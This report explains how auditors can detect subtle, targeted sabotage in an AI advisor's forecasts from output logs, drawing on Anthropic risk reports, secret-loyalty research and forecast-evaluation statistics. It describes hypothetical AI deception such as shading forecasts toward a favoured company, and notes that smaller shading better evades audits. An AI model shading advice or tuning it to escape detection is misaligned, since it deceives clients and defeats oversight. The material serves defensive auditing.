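# Detecting subtle, targeted sabotage in AI advice from its output records

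## What sabotage of AI advice is and what the record shows

An AI system gives advice when it forecasts an event, estimates a quantity or recommends an action to help a client make a decision. Sabotage means deliberately making that advice worse, or biasing it, to serve an end the client has not agreed to. The system might overstate the chance that a merger will go through, or rank one supplier above a better one. If it did this by large amounts in all its advice, the client would soon stop relying on it. Sabotage is harder to detect when the system gives sound advice on almost everything but shifts its answers slightly to influence a few decisions.

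The problem is older than AI. A brokerage analyst may publish earnings forecasts for a company whose business the brokerage wants to win, and economists have long used statistical tests to look for the bias that such a conflict of interest can produce. These tests also work for AI because they don't require access to the advisor's internal workings, only an output record, which is a log of each question and its context, the advice given, and the outcome if known. An auditor is anyone who examines this record to try to determine whether the advice was honest.

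### Why people worry about it

Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has discussed the danger in a series of risk reports. *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025) rated the overall risk of catastrophe from misaligned model actions "very low, but not fully negligible". The full pilot text (Anthropic, 2025) examined two settings, deployment inside the company and inside a major government.

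Anthropic's February 2026 *Sabotage Risk Report* on Claude Opus 4.6 listed "decision sabotage within major governments" as one of eight pathways to harm. On this pathway, a model that can shape the information and ideas reaching important officials uses that opportunity to steer government action towards its own ends. Anthropic believed that governments account for a large majority of the risk that doesn't come from use at AI developers.

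Anthropic thought that to influence key decisions, a model would have to choose strategically what to show to whom, across many interactions with decision-makers and their advisors, without the pattern becoming obvious. This would make the sabotage easier to detect from records, because many small attempts leave many entries to average over. Anthropic also thought that the organisations running the model would have a fairly good chance of noticing, either from the model's visible reasoning or through "clumsy or inexplicable recommendations". It rated this chance of detection as only a weak mitigating factor, because it can monitor outside organisations far less closely than its own staff. It relied mainly on evidence that the model has no consistent inclination to sabotage.

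It seems unwise to count on sabotaged advice being clumsy. If an AI forecasts 55% where an honest advisor would have said 50%, the forecast can be plausibly explained, and an official reading it has no reason to question it. Anthropic was also more confident that Opus 4.6 has no dangerous goal in general than that it has none in some narrow subset of interactions, because the evidence about narrow goals depends on which scenarios the testers try.

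Six months later, Anthropic's *Risk Report* of August 2026 listed among its limitations the possibility that context-dependent misalignment, meaning misbehaviour confined to particular circumstances, is harder to find and more harmful than the company expects. The report still included the government pathway. *Anthropic sees AI risks rising, no plan to release stronger "Model 2"* (Axios, 2026) reported that the company had raised its overall rating for misalignment in high-stakes situations from "very low" to "low", citing recent cybersecurity incidents.

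According to Zvi Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*, the company raised the rating because it had become less certain, though it thought its arguments would probably still support "very low". The rating also covers all eight pathways together, so the change is not evidence that anyone has caught a model tilting its advice. Mowshowitz, a writer on AI who reads these reports closely, would himself say at least "low" and leans towards "medium". He also doubts that a narrow goal is much safer than a pervasive one, since the triggering context might be exactly the situation in which the model has a lot to gain. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) examined the company's case on behalf of the evaluation group METR in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, but they worked solely from Anthropic's internal version of the report and describe their review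 as relatively lightweight.

Much of the reassurance in the August report rests on the claim that models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic accepts that many of its other claims would fail if this one did. Part of the evidence, as he summarises it, is that current models are bad at reasoning without writing the reasoning down, so a plan to deceive would tend to show up in the text they produce while working. A client who buys advice from an AI company may never see that text, but an audit of the output record does not depend on it.

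A model's advice can also serve someone else's goals even if the model has none of its own. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat*, a position paper at a 2026 machine-learning conference, defines a secretly loyal model as one whose outputs or actions advance the interests of a specific actor, without disclosure of that loyalty to operators, auditors or users. The actor, which the paper calls the principal, could be a hostile state or an executive at the company that built the model. Researchers have already trained small-scale versions of such models that evade audits that examine only their outputs, though the auditors questioned the models rather than studying years of their forecasts.

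The closest thing to a real-world case is a deployed frontier model that, according to the same paper, systematically consulted one individual's views before answering some politically sensitive queries. The model was Grok 4, and the individual was Elon Musk, whose company xAI built it. xAI described the behaviour as unintended, so this was probably not a planted loyalty, and nobody has shown that it made the answers worse. A log of questions and answers would not have recorded the consultation, which was an intermediate step, but it might have shown the answers drifting towards Musk's opinions on topics where he had them. An auditor who suspected a particular principal could at least check for such drift.

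### The contents of an output record

One line of a record might look like this, with invented entries:

| Field | Entry | Use in an audit |
|---|---|---|
| Question | Will the regulator license the company's new plant by 30 June? | Fixes in advance what counts as "yes" |
| Time | 3 February, 10:14 | Separates what the advisor could have known from later news |
| Context | The ministry's briefing file, the client's identity, the model version | Allows sorting of the records into groups |
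| Advice | 55%, with a paragraph of reasons | The thing under audit |
| Outcome | No licence, so 0 (a "yes" would be 1) | The yardstick |

The context field is easy to neglect, but the auditor needs it to tell which questions concern a particular company, and so to check whether the advisor treats that company's affairs differently from everything else. The field also shows what information the advisor had, which helps the auditor distinguish a failure to use a document in the briefing file from a failure to predict something unforeseeable, such as an earthquake.

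Outcomes are the hardest part of the record to use. Some aren't known until years after the advice was given. When the advice is a recommendation, the record shows at best how the chosen option turned out, not how the rejected ones would have. Advice can also change the outcome the auditor wants to judge it by. For example, a forecast that a project will fail may persuade the client to cancel it, which makes the forecast look accurate.

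The record does not include the advisor's beliefs, meaning the probability that its own processing of the evidence would support. It also omits the reasoning that led to the advice. The log includes a paragraph of stated reasons, but that is also an output, and a dishonest advisor can write a good one. The model's weights, the learned numbers that determine how it responds, are missing too, though researchers with full access can probe them directly. Anthropic's August definition, as Mowshowitz reports it, treats misalignment as a property of the computation behind an answer, even when the output looks benign, so a model could be misaligned on every line of a log that looks ordinary.

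One advantage of the log is that a client can keep it without anyone's permission. A log may also already exist that nobody has read. For example, Anthropic's automated monitoring of its own staff's use of Claude leaves out some non-coding work, but the company logs most of what the monitoring doesn't cover.

### Error, bias, shading and sabotage

The forecast error is the outcome minus the forecast. Suppose the best attainable probability for an event is *p*, the advisor's belief is *b*, its published forecast is *f*, and the outcome *y* is 1 or 0. Then the error splits into three parts:

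*y* − *f* = (*y* − *p*) + (*p* − *b*) + (*b* − *f*)

The term *y* − *p* is luck. An event with a 50% chance either happens or does not, so even a perfect forecaster is off by 0.5 every time. The term *p* − *b* is honest misjudgement, and *b* − *f* is the difference between what the advisor believes and what it tells the client. The auditor sees only the sum of these three terms, which is the left side of the equation.

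Random error is the part of that sum with no consistent direction. It includes luck and misjudgements that are too high on one question and too low on the next. These errors cancel out over many records.

General bias does not cancel out. If an advisor is too optimistic about everything, its average *p* − *b* across the whole log will be below zero. This defect isn't sinister, and it is comparatively easy to correct because the auditor can average all the errors and the client can then lower every forecast by the same amount.

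Shading means moving a forecast slightly away from what the advisor believes, always in a chosen direction. In targeted shading, the advisor does this only on a subset of questions, called the target context, and reports its beliefs faithfully on the rest. The average over the whole log therefore hardly changes, and a uniform correction would distort the faithful forecasts while barely correcting the shaded ones.

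An advisor commits sabotage when it shapes its advice to serve a purpose the client has not accepted. If a water authority asks its advisor to err on the high side about floods, shading the forecasts upward is not sabotage. An advisor can also commit sabotage without shading any number, for instance by leaving the best option off a list. Anthropic uses the term somewhat differently, and its usage has changed. Its February definition included tampering that happens "inadvertently" if it raises the risk of catastrophe, but the August threat model, on Mowshowitz's reading, excludes honest mistakes.

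The formula also shows why the last step, from shading to sabotage, is the hard one. Outcomes alone can reveal a tilt but not the motive behind it. Suppose a model's training data contained a great deal of one company's publicity, and the model sincerely believed 55% where the right figure is 50%. The five points would then sit in *p* − *b* instead of *b* − *f*, but the log would be identical to that of an advisor that believed 50% and wrote 55%.

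### A running example and some statistical vocabulary

In a hypothetical case, an AI advisor issues 20,000 yes-or-no forecasts a year, all on events with near-even odds. In the 800 forecasts that affect one company's interests, the advisor deliberately raises the probability it reports by 5 percentage points. Its other 19,200 forecasts are honest.

Even a five-point change in the estimated chance of success can change a client's decision when the odds are near even. A client who goes ahead whenever success is more likely than not will decline at 48% and proceed at 53%.

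In the simplest version, each of the 800 events really has a 50% chance and the advisor puts each at 55%. Someone who trusted the forecasts would expect 440 events to happen, but only about 400 will. The auditor has to judge whether a shortfall of about 40 is more than bad luck.

An auditor usually starts with a null hypothesis, an assumption that nothing is wrong, stated precisely enough to calculate with. Here it would be that the errors on the company's questions average zero apart from luck. The auditor then calculates the standard error, which is the typical size of the chance variation in an average and shrinks with the square root of the number of records. A single event at even odds has a standard deviation of 50 percentage points, so the standard error for an average over 800 independent events is 50 divided by the square root of 800, or about 1.8 points. A gap of 5 points is 2.8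 standard errors. If the advice were honest, luck would produce a gap at least that large, in either direction, in roughly one year out of 200.

In any real year, luck will push the gap above or below the 5 points that the shading produces, so the auditor needs to fix a threshold beforehand. The false-positive rate is the probability that an honest advisor crosses that threshold. By convention it is often set at 5%, which corresponds to a gap of about 3.5 points in either direction on these 800 forecasts. Power is the probability that the test detects a bias of a given size when it is there. In this example it is about 80% if the auditor already knows which 800 questions to examine. Raising the threshold protects honest advisors but lets more dishonest ones through, so with a fixed number of records, moving the threshold can't improve both the false-positive rate and power.

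Detecting the shading depends heavily on knowing which forecasts to check. Across all 20,000 forecasts, it shifts the average error by only 0.2 percentage points, less than the standard error of 0.35, so an auditor who checks only the overall average will almost certainly miss it.

The same is true of the most common measure of forecasting accuracy, the Brier score. It is the average squared difference between forecast and outcome, so lower is better, and a forecaster who always says 50% scores 0.25. For an event with probability *p* and a forecast *f*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*f* − *p*)². Only the second term depends on the forecast, so shading a forecast by 0.05 adds 0.0025 to the score on that question. Because the advisor shades 4% of its questions, its score for the year worsens by 0.0001. If the true probabilities are even ten points above or below 50%, luck alone typically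 moves the yearly score by about 0.0007, seven times as much.

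## Testing forecasts against outcomes

Once outcomes are known, an auditor can check whether the forecast errors follow a lasting pattern, which would point to misjudgement or deliberate shading rather than luck. The simplest tests need no theory about where the bias might be, but they are poor at detecting bias confined to a few questions. To detect it more reliably, the auditor has to specify the context in which they suspect it.

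### The mean-error test

The mean-error test checks whether the average forecast error is zero. A negative average means the forecasts were too high on average. The auditor divides the average error by its standard error, and a result beyond about 2 in either direction would be rare for an unbiased advisor. Economists often call this the Holden-Peel test, after a 1990 paper by K. Holden and D. A. Peel.

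This test is worth running even when a bias looks obvious. *Can Language Models Learn to Forecast Stock Prices?* (2026) found that GPT-5.6, Claude Fable 5 and GLM-5.3 predicted gains on about 70% of tasks, although only 51% of the actual returns were positive. The models may well be too optimistic in general, but these percentages don't prove it, because a forecaster who expected every share to rise slightly would predict gains on every task without being biased. Averaging the actual returns minus the forecast returns would show whether the forecasts were too high overall.

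The test is weak against targeted shading. Applied to all 20,000 forecasts in the running example, it would flag the shading advisor in about 9% of years, compared with 5% for an honest one.

### The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression

A forecaster can have an average error of zero and still be wrong in a systematic way, for instance by exaggerating in both directions. The standard test for this goes back to Mincer and Zarnowitz (1969), in *The Evaluation of Economic Forecasts*. It fits a straight line through the outcomes plotted against the forecasts:

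outcome = *a* + *b* × forecast + error

Here *b* is the slope of the line, not the advisor's belief. If the forecasts are right on average at every level, the line is the diagonal, with *a* = 0 and *b* = 1. Other values describe different faults, as these invented cases show:

| Estimates | Fault | What happens to events given 70% and 30% |
|---|---|---|
| *a* = −5 points, *b* = 1 | Every forecast is too high by the same amount | They occur 65% and 25% of the time |
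| *a* = 20 points, *b* = 0.6 | Forecasts are too extreme | They occur 62% and 38% of the time |
| *a* = −20 points, *b* = 1.4 | Forecasts are too timid | They occur 78% and 22% of the time |
| *a* = 50 points, *b* = 0 | Forecasts carry no information | Both occur 50% of the time |

An advisor whose forecasts average 50% could be too extreme, too timid or useless in these ways and still pass the mean-error test. The auditor tests *a* = 0 and *b* = 1 together because errors in the two estimates tend to offset each other, so testing each one separately can mislead. The usual method is a Wald test, which measures how far the pair of estimates lies from (0, 1) relative to their joint sampling error.

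The slope is also a fair test of whether forecasts are too small. Even an efficient forecast is usually smaller than the outcome, because the outcome includes luck that nobody could have predicted. In the stock-price study, the three leading models' typical forecasts were only 0.37 to 0.44 times the size of the actual move. The paper counts this as a weakness, but a slope above 1 would be better evidence that the forecasts were too small.

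As an example of targeted shading, suppose that the advisor's 19,200 honest forecasts are divided equally among 40%, 45%, 50%, 55% and 60%, and are all correct. The 800 events that concern the company have a 50% chance, but the advisor puts them at 55%. The expected slope is then 0.98, with a standard error of 0.05. The joint test flags this advisor about 9% of the time, no better than the mean-error test, because the regression sorts records only by the size of the forecast and so mixes the shaded forecasts with 3,840 honest ones at 55%.

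### Adding the suspected context

An efficient forecast is one whose errors nobody could have predicted from information available when it was made. The orthogonality test checks this directly. The auditor picks a variable *x* known at the time, such as the month or the sum of money at stake, and regresses the forecast error on it:

forecast error = *c* + *d* × *x* + noise

For an efficient forecast, *c* and *d* are both zero. Subtracting the forecast from both sides of the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression gives the special case in which *x* is the forecast itself.

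To test for targeted shading, the auditor sets *x* to 1 for every question in the suspected target context and to 0 for all others. The regression's estimate of *c* is then the average error outside the target context, and its estimate of *d* is the average error inside minus the average error outside. If the advisor adds 5 points to its forecasts about the company, it lowers the signed errors on those questions by 5 points, so *d* estimates the shading with its sign reversed. In the running example, *d* should be near −5 points, and the test flags the advisor about 79% of the time.

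The same advisor can therefore pass the overall test and fail this one. Averaging over the full 20,000 questions instead of the company's 800 reduces the average shading by a factor of 25, from 5 points to 0.2. The noise in the average falls only with the square root of the number of records, so it shrinks by a factor of 5. This makes the signal-to-noise ratio five times worse in the full log.

Shading can be even harder to detect when opposite errors cancel. Suppose the advisor also lowers its forecasts by 5 points on 800 questions about the company's main rival. The average error across the whole log is now zero apart from chance, and adding more records won't change that. An auditor who gives each company its own indicator variable would expect coefficients near −5 and +5.

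Comparing the 800 questions with the other questions lets the auditor separate bias toward the company from general optimism. Suppose the advisor is 3 points too optimistic about everything and adds 5 more points for the company. A mean-error test on the 800 questions alone would give −8, which overstates the targeted part. The regression puts the 3 points into *c* and leaves *d* at −5.

This works only if the advisor's honest misjudgement is about the same inside and outside the target context. A company in an unfamiliar industry might get worse forecasts for innocent reasons. Overconfidence can also look like targeting. An advisor with a slope of 0.6 in the table above will be 8 points too high whenever it says 70%, so if most of its forecasts about one company are high, it will seem to favour that company. The auditor can reduce this problem by including the forecast as a second variable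 in the regression, along with the topic and how far ahead the event is, or by comparing the company only with similar ones.

Predictable errors are also common where no motive exists. *Debiasing LLMs by Fine-tuning* (2026) tested a language model on forecasting artificial random series, from which it had nothing to gain, and found that the model's latest forecast revisions predicted its errors in all six conditions tested.

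### The Bank of Korea's inflation forecasts

The Bank of Korea, South Korea's central bank, sets the country's inflation target and publishes inflation forecasts. Seong and Lee (2025), in *Are the Bank of Korea's Inflation Forecasts Biased Toward the Target?*, suspected that policy considerations might make it hard for the bank to stay objective. They grouped its half-yearly forecasts from 1999 to 2024 by how far ahead they were made and tested each group separately.

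They then repeated the mean-error test separately for forecasts made when inflation was below the target and those made when it was above. This is an orthogonality test with a context indicator, written so that each context has its own average error. The p-values in the table give the probability that luck alone would produce a result at least as extreme.

| Quarters ahead | Forecasts | Average error (percentage points) | p-value, overall mean-error test | p-value, test split by context |
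|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45 | −0.08 | 0.06 | 0.18 |
| 1 | 36 | −0.20 | 0.10 | under 0.01 |
| 2 | 42 | −0.23 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| 3 | 25 | −0.30 | 0.52 | under 0.01 |
| 4 | 26 | 0.13 | 0.76 | 0.68 |

At the usual 5% threshold, the overall test finds no bias at any horizon, but the split test finds bias at one quarter and three quarters ahead. At those two horizons, the bank's inflation forecasts were too high when inflation was below the target and too low when it was above, so they leaned towards the target in both cases. These opposite errors largely cancel out in the overall average. According to Seong and Lee, other economists have found the same pattern in the European Central Bank's forecasts.

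The bank's three-quarter growth forecasts, by contrast, were too high by half a percentage point on average. The mean-error test detected this with only 24 forecasts because most of the errors were in the same direction. The Mincer-Zarnowitz regression can also detect problems when errors average out, as they did in the four-quarter inflation forecasts. Their average error was close to zero, but the slope was only 0.42, and the joint test rejected the hypothesis that the intercept was zero and the slope was one.

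It also matters whether the forecaster could have known the context at the time. The bank knew whether inflation was above its target when it made each forecast. Some earlier studies sorted Korean forecasts by whether the economy was in recession, using official dates that the statistics office sets only later. A forecaster can't be at fault for failing to use a label that didn't exist yet. An auditor who defined the target context as "questions on which the company did badly" would make a worse mistake, because that label depends on the outcome and would produce negative errors even for an honest advisor.

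The evidence for a lean is moderate. The three-quarter result rests on 15 forecasts made below the target and 10 above it, and because the bank's errors tend to persist from one period to the next, these provide less information than 25 independent forecasts would. The lean is also absent four quarters ahead, which is odd because that is where a forecaster has the most freedom to give the target as the forecast.

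Seong and Lee also tried removing the estimated bias from later forecasts, which should have made them more accurate if the bias were stable. From 2016 to 2019 the correction made almost no difference. The typical error after correction was 0.99 times the original one quarter ahead and 1.05 times three quarters ahead. From 2020 to mid-2024 it made the forecasts clearly worse, with ratios of 1.27 and 1.29. The pandemic made this a harsh test, and gaps in the early data left little to estimate the correction from. The check is still worth copying. An auditor who thinks an advisor has added 5 points to its forecasts for one company can subtract 5 points from next year's forecasts for that company and see whether they improve.

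Even a firm result would not show that the central bank published numbers it didn't believe, because a bank that expects its policy to work will honestly forecast a return to the target.

### Calibration of probabilities

When forecasts are probabilities, the auditor can group them by level and plot how often the events in each group happened, which gives a calibration curve. *Statistical Inference for Score Decompositions* (Dimitriadis and Puke, 2026) explains that the Mincer-Zarnowitz regression is in essence a straight-line version of this curve. The curve can also reveal faults that a straight line misses, such as when an advisor is accurate near 50% but overconfident at both extremes. But each point on the curve is estimated from fewer records than the line is.

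In the running example, the group at 55% contains 3,840 honest forecasts and 800 shaded ones. About 54.1% of its events will happen, which is 0.9 percentage points below the forecast, with a standard error of 0.7. That gap is too small to cause alarm. A test of all five points on the curve together flags the advisor about 12% of the time.

If the auditor draws a separate curve for the company, the honest forecasts of 55% come true 55% of the time and the shaded ones 50% of the time. This is called calibration within a context. Multicalibration extends it to large collections of overlapping groups, though an auditor who suspects a single target needs only one extra group. *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017) proposed multicalibration as a protection against discrimination.

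Useless forecasts can still be calibrated, which is a well-known loophole. *The Sample Complexity of Multicalibration* (2026) notes that someone who always forecasts the overall average is calibrated when nobody checks separate groups. In the running example, an advisor would pass by giving every event a 50% chance.

### Splitting the Brier score

To separate honest numbers from useful ones, forecasters split the Brier score into three parts. Let group *k* contain a share *w*ₖ of the records, with forecast *f*ₖ and observed frequency *q*ₖ, and let *m* be the frequency of events across the whole log. Then:

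Brier score = Σ *w*ₖ(*f*ₖ − *q*ₖ)² − Σ *w*ₖ(*q*ₖ − *m*)² + *m*(1 − *m*)

The first sum is miscalibration, the gap between the advisor's forecasts and what happened. The second is discrimination, which measures how well the forecasts separate likely events from unlikely ones. It has a minus sign because better discrimination improves the score. The last term is uncertainty, the score from always forecasting the overall frequency.

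*Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) sets out the algebra. In a group of events that all received the forecast *f*, a share *q* happen, each with a squared error of (*f* − 1)², and the rest each have a squared error of *f*². The group's average squared error is *q*(*f* − 1)² + (1 − *q*)*f*², which equals (*f* − *q*)² + *q*(1 − *q*). Averaged over the groups, the (*f* − *q*)² terms give miscalibration and the *q*(1 − *q*) terms give uncertainty minus discrimination.

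In the running example, shading adds 0.0001 to the yearly score, but only about 0.000017 of that, roughly a sixth, appears in the miscalibration term. The rest appears as lower discrimination, because the advisor has mixed events with a 50% chance into a group that otherwise has a 55% chance. An honest advisor who couldn't tell those events apart would produce the same result.

Until recently, auditors lacked good ways to judge whether a forecaster's miscalibration or discrimination was larger than chance would produce, especially when comparing two forecasters. Dimitriadis and Puke developed tests for this. They correct the forecasts with a Mincer-Zarnowitz regression, then define miscalibration as how much the correction improves the score and discrimination as how much the corrected forecasts beat a constant one. They also work out how much each measure varies by chance, so an auditor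 can test whether it is zero or whether it differs between two forecasters.

Their regression can include variables besides the forecast. If an audit includes the target indicator, the correction lowers the company's forecasts from 55% to 50%, and the entire 0.0001 is then counted as miscalibration.

Dimitriadis and Puke applied the method to two American inflation surveys, one of professional forecasters and one of consumers, over 154 quarters. The overall scores did not differ significantly (p = 0.284), and calibration was similar, but the professionals discriminated significantly better between high and low inflation (p = 0.037). In simulations where the forecasters differed in only one component, testing that component detected the difference more often than comparing total scores did.

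The second application shows the risk of relying on calibration alone. Banks forecast the loss that they should exceed on only 1% of days. Over 3,617 trading days, the model with the best score failed the calibration test (p = 0.003), while a crude method that takes the figure from the past 250 days had the worst score but passed (p = 0.321). The crude method's forecasts changed slowly, and it is easier to be calibrated with forecasts that vary little from day to day. A client who dismissed advisors for failing such a test could end up with a worse advisor.

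Comparing raw scores between contexts is also unreliable. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (Li, Li and Cong, 2026) scored six language models on 3,000 resolved questions from the prediction market Polymarket. On questions that resolved from mid-2025 onwards, Claude Opus 4.6 had a Brier score (lower is better) of 0.129 for weather and 0.229 for geopolitics. Its predecessor, Opus 4.1, scored 0.102 on the same geopolitics questions. This gap is weak evidence of sabotage, because there were only 34 geopolitics questions and the gap was picked for its size from results across nine categories and six models. A raw score also depends on how hard the questions are and how often the answer is yes. The sign of the average error would be more informative, because a model that shades its forecasts shifts them in a particular direction.

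### Over- and under-reaction to stock news

The orthogonality test can also check whether a market is efficient. Today's share price is roughly a forecast of what the company is worth, so in an efficient market, nothing known today should predict much of next week's price move relative to other shares. *Thinking Fast, Trading Late* (Dehkordi, Parvini and colleagues, 2026) used this idea to test whether language models can tell when the market has overreacted or underreacted to news.

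The researchers gave the models news about companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American firms, with names and dates removed. Each model estimated how far the news should move the share price. The researchers then regressed the following week's price move on the model's estimate and that day's price move, both known by the close of trading. Their hypothesis required a positive coefficient on the model's estimate, as expected if the market tends to underreact to news, and a negative coefficient on the day's move, as expected if the market overreacts in ways the news doesn't justify.

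The test covered 17,188 cases from January to July 2026 and did not support the hypothesis. For the main model, which the researchers had trained themselves, the coefficient was −0.044 (standard error 0.149) on the estimate and −0.015 (standard error 0.012) on the day's move. For d1-ultra, a commercial model, the coefficient on the estimate was −0.076 (standard error 0.031), clearly in the wrong direction. In 5,021 cases d1-ultra's estimates implied that the market had underreacted, and on average those prices had still not caught up 20 trading days later.

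The test treated the market's price as the forecast and used the models' readings only as a variable that might predict the price's errors. A null result means that the readings did not help, either because the price already reflected the news or because the readings were too noisy. It does not show whether the models themselves overreact or are otherwise biased.

Dehkordi and colleagues separately measured the calibration error of the models' own probabilities, which is the average gap between the stated probability of the likeliest outcome and how often that outcome occurred. The commercial models were all overconfident, with errors from 0.209 to 0.361. The researchers' own model had an error of only 0.057, but mainly because its probabilities stayed very close to the historical averages, which is a milder form of the constant-forecast loophole.

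Removing the names did not reliably hide the companies. The commercial models identified the right company from four candidates in the same sector in 62% to 74% of cases, compared with 28% for a guess that ignored the text. A client therefore can't rely on anonymised questions to stop an advisor from recognising the one company the advisor favours. All the models were also released after the test period, so their training data may include some of the outcomes. In an audit, that would make an advisor's past forecasts look better than its future ones will be.

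The study's procedure may be its most useful lesson for auditors. The researchers wrote down their hypotheses before analysing any data, stored a cryptographic fingerprint of the plan and the code, and only then unlocked the 2026 outcomes. This preregistration mattered because their own model's estimates had a correlation of 0.065 with the day's price moves in the last quarter used for selection, but only 0.020 in the locked period.

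A later exploratory analysis covered 75 combinations of a model and a condition, such as the type of news or the time it arrived. Eight passed a strict rule in two separate quarters of 2025. In the 2026 data, five of those eight effects changed sign and the other three were small. An auditor who tries 75 possible target contexts and reports the most suspicious one is likely to accuse an honest advisor. The 79% chance of detection in the running example therefore applies only if the auditor chose the company before looking at the errors.

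## How many forecasts an audit needs

An auditor who has chosen a target context in advance still needs enough resolved forecasts to tell shading from luck. The number depends on how large the shading is, how unpredictable the events are, what share of the sampled forecasts are honest, and how correlated the outcomes are. Figures with no named source are this report's own calculations from the formulas shown.

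### Sample size for a known target

Suppose the auditor tests whether the average error on *n* target forecasts is zero. If the individual errors have a standard deviation of σ, their average has a standard error of σ/√*n*. At the usual 5% level, the auditor flags the advisor when the average error is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

If the advisor raises every forecast by *d*, the average error will vary around −*d* instead of zero. It has an 80% chance of crossing the threshold when −*d* lies 0.84 standard errors beyond it, because 80% of a normal bell curve lies to one side of that point. The shading must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.80 standard errors. Setting *d* equal to 2.80 × σ/√*n* and solving for *n* gives:

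*n* = (1.96 + 0.84)² × σ² / *d*²

Both multipliers are standard values listed in *Statistical primer*, a guide to power calculations. For a yes-or-no event with probability *p*, the variance σ² is *p*(1 − *p*), or 0.25 at even odds. An auditor who wants a stricter test must replace (1.96 + 0.84)², which is 7.85, with a larger factor. *The experimental design of postmortem studies* gives 10.51 for 90% power and 11.68 for a 1% false-positive rate. The table shows how many forecasts each standard requires at even odds.

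| Shading (percentage points) | 80% power, 5% level | 90% power, 5% level | 80% power, 1% level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 19,600 | 26,300 | 29,200 |
| 2 | 4,900 | 6,570 | 7,300 |
| 5 | 785 | 1,050 | 1,170 |
| 10 | 196 | 263 | 292 |

In the running example, the advisor shades 800 forecasts a year by 5 points, so the auditor needs about a year of records. Testing those 800 forecasts alone gives 81% power. The regression described earlier had 79%, because it compares the 800 with the other 19,200, whose average error is also uncertain. That comparison would double the number of target forecasts needed if the two groups were the same size, but the honest group is 24 times as large, so the number rises only from 785 to 818.

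Halving the shading quadruples the number of records an audit needs, which favours a patient advisor. Suppose the honest probabilities are spread evenly between 40% and 60%, and the client goes ahead whenever the forecast is above 50%. Shading by 5 points changes a quarter of the decisions, or about 196 by the time the auditor has the 785 records needed. Shading by 1 point changes only 5% of decisions, but the auditor needs 19,600 records, and by then the advisor has changed about 980 decisions. The client's total loss is about the same in both cases, because the smaller shading changes only decisions that were closer to break-even. But an advisor that cares about how many decisions go its way does better with the smaller shading.

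Even odds are close to the worst case for the auditor. If the events have a 90% chance, the variance is 0.09 and detecting a 5-point shift takes about 283 forecasts. The auditor can estimate the variance from the log, since it equals the Brier score minus the square of the average error.

Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked three older models to forecast 568 resolved questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Their forecasts were too high on average, by 12 percentage points for GPT-4o, 7 for Claude Sonnet and 14 for Gemini 1.5 Pro. The models leaned towards "yes" in general, with no sign of a motive. Claude's Brier score was 0.161, so its error variance was about 0.156 and its bias was more than four standard errors from zero. With that variance, an auditor could detect 5 points of shading with about 490 forecasts. That number is somewhat too low, because the models had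 probably seen some of the answers in training. On the 414 questions that Spiro considered unlikely to have leaked, Claude's score was 0.212, so the auditor would need roughly 640 forecasts.

### How honest forecasts dilute the evidence

In the running example, the mean-error test on all 20,000 forecasts had only about 9% power. If a share *s* of the forecasts is shaded by *d*, pooling reduces the average shading to *s* × *d*. Replacing *d* with *s* × *d* in the sample-size formula multiplies the total number of records needed by 1/*s*². Only a share *s* of those records belongs to the target context, so the number of target records needed rises by a factor of 1/*s*. In the example *s* is 4%, so the auditor needs 25 times as many target records, or about 19,600. A log containing that many would have about 490,000 forecasts and take more than 24 years to collect.

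Most real auditors would be somewhere between these extremes, with a suspicion that roughly matches the target:

| Forecasts tested | Number tested | Number shaded | Average shading (points) | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All the company's questions | 800 | 800 | 5 | 81% |
| Half the company's questions | 400 | 400 | 5 | 52% |
| The company's questions and 800 others | 1,600 | 800 | 2.5 | 52% |
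| The company's whole industry | 4,000 | 800 | 1 | 24% |
| The whole log | 20,000 | 800 | 0.2 | 9% |

An audit loses exactly as much power when it misses half of the shaded forecasts as when it includes one honest forecast for each shaded one. Testing many narrower groups might help, but each extra test adds another chance of a false alarm.

Hai and Li (2026), in *When and Why Do Linear Bias Probes Fail?*, found the same kind of dilution in a different type of audit. They studied probes, which are simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activity, here to find out whether the model encodes social stereotypes. A probe that works almost perfectly when every sentence mentions a person's gender works much less well when only some do. Hai and Li calculated the smallest share of informative sentences at which a probe can detect the signal, and found that this minimum shrinks only with the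 square root of the sample size. Halving it therefore takes four times as many sentences, which matches the 1/*s*² rule. When the share is below the minimum, they recommend that auditors report a negative result as "underpowered" rather than as evidence that the model is unbiased.

### Why accuracy scores are a poor alarm

Shading a forecast by 5 percentage points adds only 0.0025 to the expected Brier score on each affected question, so a client who investigates only when the advisor's accuracy drops could miss it.

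The most favourable case for this approach is one where the auditor somehow has the honest forecast *p* for every question and can compare scores question by question. For an outcome *y*, the shaded forecast's score minus the honest forecast's score is:

(*p* + *d* − *y*)² − (*p* − *y*)² = *d*² + 2*d*(*p* − *y*)

On average the second term is zero, which leaves a mean difference of *d*². Its variance is 4*d*²*p*(1 − *p*), a special case of a formula that Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), in *Foresight Arena*, derived for comparing AI forecasters with market prices. Putting both into the sample-size formula gives:

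*n* = 4 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × *p*(1 − *p*) / *d*²

This is four times as many as the signed-error test needs. Detecting 5 points of shading takes 3,140 target forecasts instead of 785, and with only 800 the power is 29%.

The score comparison needs more records than the signed-error test because the two methods test different hypotheses. When the honest forecast is 50% and the shaded one is 55%, their expected Brier scores are equal if the events happen 52.5% of the time. The score comparison therefore tests whether the true frequency differs from 52.5%, while the signed-error test tests whether it differs from 55%. If the true frequency is 50%, those differences are 2.5 and 5 percentage points, and halving the difference quadruples the records needed.

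A reader of *Comparing Two Forecasters in an Ideal World*, a simulation study by a Metaculus employee, gave an example of how comparing scores can mislead. Suppose that 51 independent events each have a 45% chance of happening, and a biased forecaster gives each one 55%. The biased forecaster will score better than a perfect one if more than half the events happen, and there is a 24% chance of that. With 201 events, the chance is still 8%. The study itself compared a perfect forecaster with one who made random errors. With 100 questions, even a fairly large difference in skill was statistically significant less than half the time.

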